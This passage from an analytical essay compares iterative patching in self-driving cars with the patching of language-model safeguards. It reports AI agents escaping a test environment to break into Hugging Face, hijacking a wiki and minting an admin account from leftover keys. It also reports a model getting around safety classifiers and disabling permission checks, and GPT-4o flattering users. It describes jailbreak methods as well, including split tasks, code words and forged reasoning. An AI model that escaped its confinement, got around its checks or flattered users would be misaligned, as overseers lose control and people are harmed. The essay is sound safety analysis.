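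1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak styles. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary harmless text and trains two filters on the whole collection, one for prompts and one for answers.

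The output filter scores the answer as the model writes it, estimating at each word or part of a word whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

The study's two main results come from different systems. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, so Anthropic could not have released it.

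The second system needed less computation and was far less strict. It cut the success rate of a prepared set of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The attacks used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the filters were recognising more than familiar wording. However, Sharma and colleagues didn't have people attack this version by hand, and a bug-bounty programme later mentioned in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* turned up one universal jailbreak.

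These filters can catch a disguise that nobody has reported yet, whereas the rapid-response patches needed at least one example first. But a filter trained on rules about chemical weapons does not protect against fraud.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed two general ways around the first filters. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in innocent-sounding code words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced the second problem to the output filter, which checked the answer without the question. They replaced the separate input and output filters with an "exchange" classifier that checks the question and answer together.

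This approach worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so the final version first screens all traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model already computes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

In the table, a serious break is an attack that got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The amount of computation is shown relative to the first design.

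| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The new design certainly uses less compute. Its gain in robustness is less certain, because at the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new design also reduces refusals by about a third at most. Anthropic advertises an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%.

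Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours of attempts. Participants in the two-stage classifier's bounty programme found none for that classifier either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How the filters have held up in use

The very low refusal rate did not carry over to Anthropic's more capable models. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request, a less capable model answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, so up to one session in twenty may have had one. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of traffic, but the difference is large.

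Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to err on the side of blocking and launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. The retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now ask about lab results and symptoms, while virology and toxicology stayed blocked. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests but published no miss rate, so outsiders can't weigh the drop in fallbacks against any increase in missed requests.

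Cybersecurity has been harder, because attackers and defenders need much the same help. The jailbreak that prompted the government's June order came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic blocked the technique anyway, which caused more false alarms during routine coding. Fable 5.1, released in September, let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which was most of what the Amazon technique had achieved.

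External testers still found limited failures in Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that testers from Trajectory Labs, in about 74 hours, obtained useful material in ten sessions by dividing a forbidden task into requests that each looked acceptable. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, but only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical parts. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 questions, and 10a Labs got nothing usable as a weapon. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust. The Trajectory Labs sessions show one reason, which is that a filter can assess a request only by the purpose it reveals, and these testers never gave Fable 5.1 the whole task.

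### Teaching a model to reason from a policy

Deliberative alignment, a method introduced by OpenAI researchers, trains the model itself to work out whether a request is acceptable before answering it, whereas a filter leaves the model unchanged. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the procedure. A strong reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model removes poor examples. The developer then deletes the policy text from the remaining examples and trains the target model on them, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. A round of reinforcement learning that rewards safe answers often follows.

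*STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the method, sets out a policy for each of eight categories of harm, with an objective and rules for responding. One example is a request for a deceptive email to steal someone's banking details. A model that has learned why it should refuse is more likely to recognise the same request in another language or inside a short story.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested how far this carries over. They trained six small open models on reasoning from seven other models of various sizes, then tried them on three collections of harmful prompts that did not overlap with the training data. The models reasoned about safety on these prompts too, but not reliably. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt, the models answered safely more than half the time on many of the prompts they had first answered unsafely. The training had evidently influenced the models'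 answers to those prompts without making them consistently safe.

Inside the model, the unsafe answers also looked more like the work of the original model before its safety training. The researchers took this as a sign that the old behaviour had survived. When they chose the answer least like the original model's from eight candidates, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average, but scores on two general tests also fell, by about 8% and 11%. The method's success shows that the similarity is a useful warning sign, though the similarity doesn't prove that the behaviour was inherited. The experiment used models of at most 14 billion parameters, so it can't show whether much larger commercial models keep as much of their old behaviour.

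Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on text that imitates a model's private reasoning and cites an invented policy. Some models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, processed the forged text as their own reasoning and complied with requests they had otherwise refused. When the researchers reworded the text to keep its meaning but not the model's style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The attack therefore depended mostly on the text's style, which suggests that a model that has learned sound rules can still misidentify the source of a stated rule.

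### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people without anyone attacking it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

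OpenAI's first repair was a change to the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which the company said quickly mitigated much of the harm. This left the model's weights unchanged, so the new instructions had to counteract a tendency to flatter that was still there. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed everything the update had added, including any improvements, and brought back any flattery already present in the older version.

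The later changes concerned how OpenAI trains and tests its models. In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to favour higher-scoring answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check", which implies that the model already tended towards sycophancy.

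In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training. This comes closest to a general fix because it changes what the training rewards. The company also promised sycophancy tests before release, a trial phase with volunteers, and the power to block a launch over a model's behaviour. It had none of these safeguards in April. The new model did well on the standard tests, and a small trial group liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off.

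A test that can block a launch is valuable, but it catches only the problems it measures. If engineers adjust each new model until it passes, the model may stop praising bad poems but still encourage someone to quit a job in anger. OpenAI's two accounts give no flattery scores for the older version, the April update or any later model, so they can't show that flattery declined even on the new tests, let alone in general. To find out, someone would have to test all of these versions on the same conversations, including some that invite kinds of flattery OpenAI had never used in training or testing.

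A 2026 measurement from another company suggests why the broader check matters. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, falsely claims to have finished a task less often than previous models did. But it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false when the harm seems low. Both behaviours concern honesty rather than flattery, and one improved while the other worsened in the same model.

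### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own with software tools. According to Scientific American, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI published a technical report on the failure and its planned repairs, so we can ask, as we did at the start, whether the fix stops the original failure, close variants, and different failures with the same cause.

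OpenAI has a fairly good answer for the original failure. Its report concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Fortune (2026) explains that the agents were running without the same safeguards because they were in an internal evaluation. OpenAI has thus published the result of the kind of replay that NHTSA requested from Tesla in 2021. However, detection would have prevented the break-in only if it had stopped the agents in time. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the plan also includes isolating the test environments and restricting their internet access, which would close the agents' route more directly.

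Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki in events that closely paralleled the July attack. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had revealed it. If the company knew of the wiki incident before July, it either made no repair or made one that was too narrow. Restricting internet access should help in both cases. It would do less to prevent an episode described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), in which an internal model found signing keys left behind by other agents and used them to create an administrator account. That model was already inside OpenAI's systems, so the relevant repairs are confining each agent and monitoring what it does.

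Whether these repairs would prevent different failures depends on the cause. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a great deal of time and computing power. If the cause is a habit of pursuing the task by any available means, a better-sealed test environment contains the habit without changing it. The plan also includes changes to training, but OpenAI published them as intentions, with no before-and-after results. OpenAI could produce such results by giving old and new models the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment and counting how often each one broke its instructions.

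This behavior has also appeared outside OpenAI. Anthropic's monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, starting other agents with their permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. During outside testing, it also exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

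There is a little evidence about how a model behaved after a repair. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* describes a model whose lapses included giving itself unnecessary permissions. OpenAI said it had seen no major safeguard failures in the several weeks since it restored limited access. That is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret without the number of tasks the model attempted, just as a few months with few reports on NHTSA's crash list are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven.

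### Layers, speed and the model underneath

Anthropic combines several imperfect defences. Sharma and colleagues measured what each one added, using a sample of prompts from the people who had attacked the prototype. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training reduced this to 14%, an input filter to 2%, and an output filter to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. Layers help most when they miss different attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the errors of their probe and a classifier than between the errors of two classifiers.

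Developers also argue that someone without expertise would need many correct answers in a row to make a weapon. Sharma and colleagues assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful attacker. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the steps probably aren't independent, since a technique that works on one question tends to work on similar ones. An attacker can also retry a failed step.

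The developer has to quickly fix any jailbreak that gets past its defenses. Anthropic released its patch for the Amazon technique within three weeks of the government's order. It has since proposed a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use or is easy to find. The scale is a sensible way to decide what to patch first. Anthropic also allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that exploits a "fundamental capability" and would take a long time to patch, which acknowledges that some jailbreaks can't be fixed quickly.

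Critics think those limits are close. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report on the Amazon technique, points out that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. In her view, the model was working as intended, and removing that ability would make it worse at repairing software. Ye and his co-authors expect that defending against text that impersonates a trusted source will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models can recognise who is speaking.

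The models behind the filters also do not seem to be improving steadily. Tested without its extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, highlights British government tests in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. However, Mythos 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model so far on one outside test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

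Whether someone can misuse Fable 5.1 depends more on its filters than on the underlying model, and so far the filters have mostly worked. Filters help much less with flattery, because no single compliment belongs on a list of restricted content. They also protect only where a developer runs them. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in which the production safeguards were off.

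## What repeated patching can achieve on roads and in language models

Carmakers and AI developers usually patch one failure, wait for the next and patch that too. How well this works depends on how many separate failures there are, how many each patch removes, and whether the failures turn up by chance or because someone is looking for them.

### Fixing failures singly or in families

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, include a simple model of this process. Suppose a system has *N* possible failures, all equally likely, and one of them comes up in each round of testing or use. If engineers haven't fixed it yet, they do so now. If they have, they gain nothing from that round. When *k* failures remain, the chance that a round produces one of them is *k*/*N*, so the average wait is *N*/*k* rounds. The total wait is

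*N*/*N* + *N*/(*N* − 1) + … + *N*/1 = *N* × *H*(*N*), where *H*(*N*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*.

With 1,000 failures, engineers need about 7,485 rounds on average to fix them all. Patching one failure at a time works quite well at first, and the first 900 fixes take about 2,300 rounds. The last 100 take about 5,190, including an average of 1,000 for the final one.

If the 1,000 failures belong to 10 families of 100, and fixing any member removes its whole family, the average number of rounds falls to 10 × *H*(10), or about 29.

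A scenario-specific patch removes one failure or a small group, while a general fix removes a family. In the model, the families are given, but people disagreed about which family Tesla's crashes belonged to. Families that come up less often also take longer to find. One that comes up once in 10,000 rounds takes 10,000 rounds to find on average, however many failures it contains.

### Whether real systems fit the model

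These totals hold only if engineers can find every failure, their repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. Neither cars nor language models fully meet these conditions.

A large fleet will eventually encounter most of the hazards its cars can't handle, but the manufacturer has to hear about them to fix them. Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from a message board. AI developers can search for failures before users run into them, but testers try only what occurs to them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may try inputs nobody considered during training.

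The number of possible failures can also grow. Letting a model read longer inputs makes new attacks possible, such as many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the input with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the number of possible attacks is unlimited, engineers can eventually fix any given attack and still always have another left to fix.

Ordinary things can combine in new ways on the road. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop at the fixed sign, let the pedestrian cross and drive on, but at the worker's sign it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Every object in both scenes is familiar, so a list of strange objects would not cover either scene.

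Later updates sometimes undo earlier protection. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses more often after a software release in August 2025, and Tesla has relaxed its monitoring of FSD drivers several times. Further training can also disrupt a language model's earlier safety training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing list of past attacks that every new version must block, along with harmless requests it must accept. Carmakers could similarly test each new version against recorded crashes and needless slowdowns.

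Chambers (2025) takes a stricter view in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, arguing that changing a single line of code or one neural network parameter invalidates any safety claim based on past operating hours. That is too strict for a change to the touchscreen's layout, but the warning is fair for neural networks, because retraining one to fix a single scene can change its response to others.

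In this model, unreliable repairs add far fewer rounds than narrow ones. If each fix removes its family only half the time, the average for ten families doubles to about 59 rounds, compared with 7,485 for narrow repairs. This assumes that engineers keep looking after a repair appears to have worked.

### Repairs that pass their own test

A repair can stop the attack it was designed for but leave the underlying flaw open. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary software. The researchers assigned two AI agents to each of 101 publicly recorded security flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. One agent wrote a working attack, and the other changed the program until that attack failed. The attacking agent then searched the repaired program for a different attack on the same flaw, for up to four rounds. Whenever it succeeded, the repair had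 to block the new attack too.

In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a repair that had blocked its original attack. It found 68 such attacks in total. Its success rate was 41% in the first round, 37% in the second and about half in the last two, although only 15 runs reached the third round and 8 the fourth. The researchers asked for distinct attacks, but their only automatic check was to reject exact repeats, so some of the new attacks may have been close copies of earlier ones.

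One of the flaws was in plexus-utils, a library used by Java build tools. It unpacked archives without checking where the files would go, so a malicious archive could write files outside the intended folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's path began with the folder's path, which blocked the reported attack. But if the folder was called "target", the path of a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" began the same way, so an archive could still write there. The maintainers closed this gap more than nine years later.

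The researchers tested the final repairs against 324 attacks that they had written and hidden from both agents, all of which the official repairs blocked. Repairs written in a single pass, with no working attack to test them against, blocked 78.1% on average. Repairs that had gone through the repeated attacks blocked 84.7%, but cost an average of $2.09 per flaw instead of $0.45. Against a smaller set of attacks that the official repairs had missed, the single-pass repairs blocked 42.1% and the repeatedly attacked repairs blocked 62.5%.

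Most of the improvement came from attacking the repaired program. Giving the repairing agent one working attack at the start made no clear difference. In one case it led the agent to fix only the route that attack had used, whereas the single-pass repair had covered more.

NHTSA asked Tesla to assess the emergency-light update against known crashes, which is much the same test that all 41 of these repairs passed. A stricter check would search the updated car for a new failure. Canesse and colleagues didn't do this for their patched language models either.

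### Failures too rare to find

Real failures are not equally likely, and some are so rare that even a large fleet may never encounter them. Suppose failure *i* occurs at a rate of *r*ᵢ per mile and engineers fix it the first time it happens. The chance that it hasn't happened after *T* miles is e^(−*r*ᵢ*T*), and in that case it continues at the same rate. Its expected contribution to future failures is therefore *r*ᵢ × e^(−*r*ᵢ*T*) per mile, and the expected total is

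*R*(*T*) = Σ *r*ᵢ e^(−*r*ᵢ*T*).

Frequent failures add little to this sum because engineers have almost certainly fixed them. Extremely rare failures add little because they hardly ever happen. The largest contribution comes from somewhere in between, where the derivative of *r*e^(−*rT*) with respect to *r*, (1 − *rT*)e^(−*rT*), is zero. That happens at *r* = 1/*T*, where the contribution is 1/(e*T*). No single failure can contribute more, so

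*R*(*T*) ≤ *N*/(e*T*).

This bound comes from research on software reliability. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, restate their earlier proof. They assume that conditions of use stay the same and that fixing one fault doesn't change how often the others cause failures.

After a billion miles of driving, the bound is one failure per 2.7 million miles with 1,000 separate failures, and one per 270 million with 10 families. The bound improves only in proportion to the distance driven. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses one critical mishap per 100 million miles as an example. To guarantee that rate, engineers would need about 37 billion miles with 1,000 separate failures, or about 370 million with 10 families. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in autumn 2025, this would take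 roughly 350 years for the separate failures and three and a half years for the families.

If engineers fix a failure only after it has happened *d* times, the bound becomes *Nd*/(e*T*). In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the security researcher Ross Anderson cites a study that found IBM fixed mainframe software faults the eighth time customers reported them. With *d* = 8, the bound for 1,000 failures worsens to one per 340,000 miles. NHTSA had already listed twelve emergency-scene crashes when Tesla released its update.

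Real software tends to do better than this worst case. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, present evidence that faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures, so relatively few are near the worst rate. They estimate that the bound is two or three times too pessimistic for complex programs. It isn't known whether road hazards vary in the same way.

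Koopman compares two fleets that each fail once per million miles before any fixes. The table gives his figures, except the final rate for 100 kinds of hazard, which follows from the formula above.

| | 100 kinds of hazard | 100,000 kinds of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds encountered in a billion miles | Nearly all | About 1% |
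| Failure rate after fixing them | One per 22 billion miles | One per 1.01 million miles |

Suppose two fleets start with the same failure rate, but one faces 100 kinds of hazard and the other 100,000. A billion miles of patching nearly eliminates failures in the first fleet and does almost nothing for the second. An engineer could tell the fleets apart by how often failures repeat. Without fixes, each fleet would have about 1,000 failures in a billion miles, of which about 900 would be repeats in the first fleet and about five in the second.

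But if the 100,000 kinds belong to 100 families of 1,000, and each fix removes a family, the two fleets are equivalent. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations for this reason, and warns that simply driving, failing and fixing may not be enough.

### Chance and adversaries

Fixing most failures helps much less when someone is looking for the rest. Suppose ten hazards each cause a tenth of a fleet's crashes. If engineers fix nine, 90% of the crashes stop, because the tenth hazard doesn't become more common. Suppose instead that ten jailbreaks work on a language model and the developer blocks nine. An attacker who knows all ten will use the tenth, and can publish it. Blocking the other nine may make it harder for newcomers to find a working jailbreak, but harm might not fall at all.

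In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson describes a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which don't follow from his assumptions and overstate the defender's chances.) The attacker will probably still get in, even though the defender has done 10,000 times as much testing.

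One solution Anderson considers is a single fix that removes many bugs at once, such as a new compiler that eliminates a common type of programming error. Another is to make the part of the system that security depends on small enough to check completely. Classifiers trained on written rules are an attempt at the first, while confining an AI agent to a sealed environment reduces how much the developer has to defend.

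Patches can still help against attackers, because finding flaws takes effort. *The worst truism in information security* objects to the saying that defenders must be perfect while attackers need only one flaw, because the saying suggests that imperfect protection is worthless. In Majumdar and Chavan's economic model, an attacker gives up once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by the defender's repair rate reaches *vs*/*c*, where *v* is the value of a working attack per unit of time, *s* is how quickly a unit of effort finds one, and *c* is the cost of that effort.

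In one illustrative example, raising the defender's repair rate by about 65% cut the chance of a break-in from 50% to 36%, because an attack that stops working sooner is worth less effort. But a defender may put resources into faster repair instead of finding flaws first. In another comparison, the chance of a break-in stayed at 58%, while the average time the system was compromised fell from 0.58 units to 0.25. That reduction helps against an attacker who is sending spam, but does little against one who needs only a single set of instructions for a weapon.

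Both cars and language models can fail by chance or because someone is trying to make them fail. GPT-4o flattered people who had done nothing to provoke it, so a patch for one kind of flattery would remove the harm from that kind. Some Tesla drivers try to defeat driver monitoring. If Tesla stops them from covering the camera, they may wear sunglasses instead, so patching one trick at a time is quite like patching jailbreaks.

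### The harm before a fix

When engineers learn of a failure from an incident, the harm has already happened. If they fix each failure the first time it occurs, 1,000 separate failures will still involve 1,000 incidents, but only 10 if the failures fall into 10 families and each fix covers a whole family. AI developers have an advantage because a tester can get a harmful answer from a model without anyone acting on it. Carmakers can use simulators and closed tracks, but, as Koopman points out, these test only situations that somebody has thought of.

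U.S. law requires carmakers to report certain crashes and declare safety defects. These requirements have limits, since Tesla reported crashes late and released its emergency-light update without a recall, but they gave NHTSA a basis for demanding answers. In the language-model cases, the public has depended more on what developers chose to disclose and on the press, which it relied on in the case of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents hijacked.

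Anderson's team found that security vendors often preferred to keep quiet about flaws and released patches only when something like television coverage forced them to. One vendor had nine months' notice before the researchers published a flaw, and spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

A supervising driver also reduces the harm, because the driver can correct a failure before it causes a crash. Suppose drivers correct nine failures in ten. If the manufacturer learns only from crashes, it finds the underlying faults more slowly, and the bound for 1,000 failures after a billion miles is still one crash per 2.7 million miles. If it also learns from every correction, the bound falls to one crash per 27 million miles. The driver also provides some protection against undiscovered hazards, which patches cannot do.

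Koopman and Widen observe that industry safety standards include assumptions based on human supervision, and that removing the driver raises a much wider range of safety concerns. Robotaxi companies partly replace the driver with remote assistants. But the car must first detect that it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

A language model's user can notice a mistaken answer and ignore it. But a person using a jailbreak wants the harmful answer, so the developer has to provide the supervision.

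### Narrow patches as a stopgap

A narrow patch can reach users long before a general fix is ready, as the emergency-light update and OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt both did. If a patch prevents even a few serious crashes while engineers work on a general fix, withholding it just because it is narrow would be hard to justify.

In *What's hard about long tails*, an online discussion, one commenter argues that many technology companies routinely build extremely complex software this way, releasing it with bugs and fixing problems as they come up. Another replies that the software remains full of bugs and is useful because it doesn't need to be highly reliable. The argument for patching therefore suits Smart Summon better than a robotaxi, which needs to be more reliable. Koopman accepts that fixing problems as they appeared may have been enough in the early stages of robotaxis, as it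 was in early aviation. But he argues that aviation would never have become as safe as it is if engineers had waited for planes to crash before fixing problems.

Critics of narrow patches worry that they relieve the pressure for a general fix. Suppose a patch immediately prevents a share *p* of crashes, and a general fix would prevent a larger share *g* after *L* years. If the patch delays the general fix by *D* years, it prevents more crashes than it costs only if

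*D* < *pL*/(*g* − *p*).

A perfect emergency-light patch could have prevented about 11% of frontal crashes, and perfectly attentive drivers perhaps 54%. If better supervision were two years away, the patch would be worth having only if it delayed that improvement by less than about six months. But about 31% of injuries happened at emergency scenes. If better supervision would also have prevented 54% of injuries, the patch would be worth a delay of up to 2.7 years. Both percentages for supervision are optimistic, so the acceptable delay was probably longer than these estimates.

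There are good reasons to expect narrow patches to delay a general fix somewhat. A patch can break up the pattern of crashes that would have led a regulator to a defect while leaving the cause in place. Managers may also move engineers to other work once complaints stop. The plexus-utils gap remained for more than nine years after the official repair, though nobody can say whether the maintainers would have found it sooner if they hadn't considered the flaw fixed.

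Tesla's emergency-light update doesn't seem to have reduced the pressure on the company much. NHTSA kept its investigation open and obtained the broader recall two years later. A regulator can allow a narrow patch as a temporary measure and keep the case open until the manufacturer shows that related failures have also declined, including ones the patch wasn't designed to prevent.
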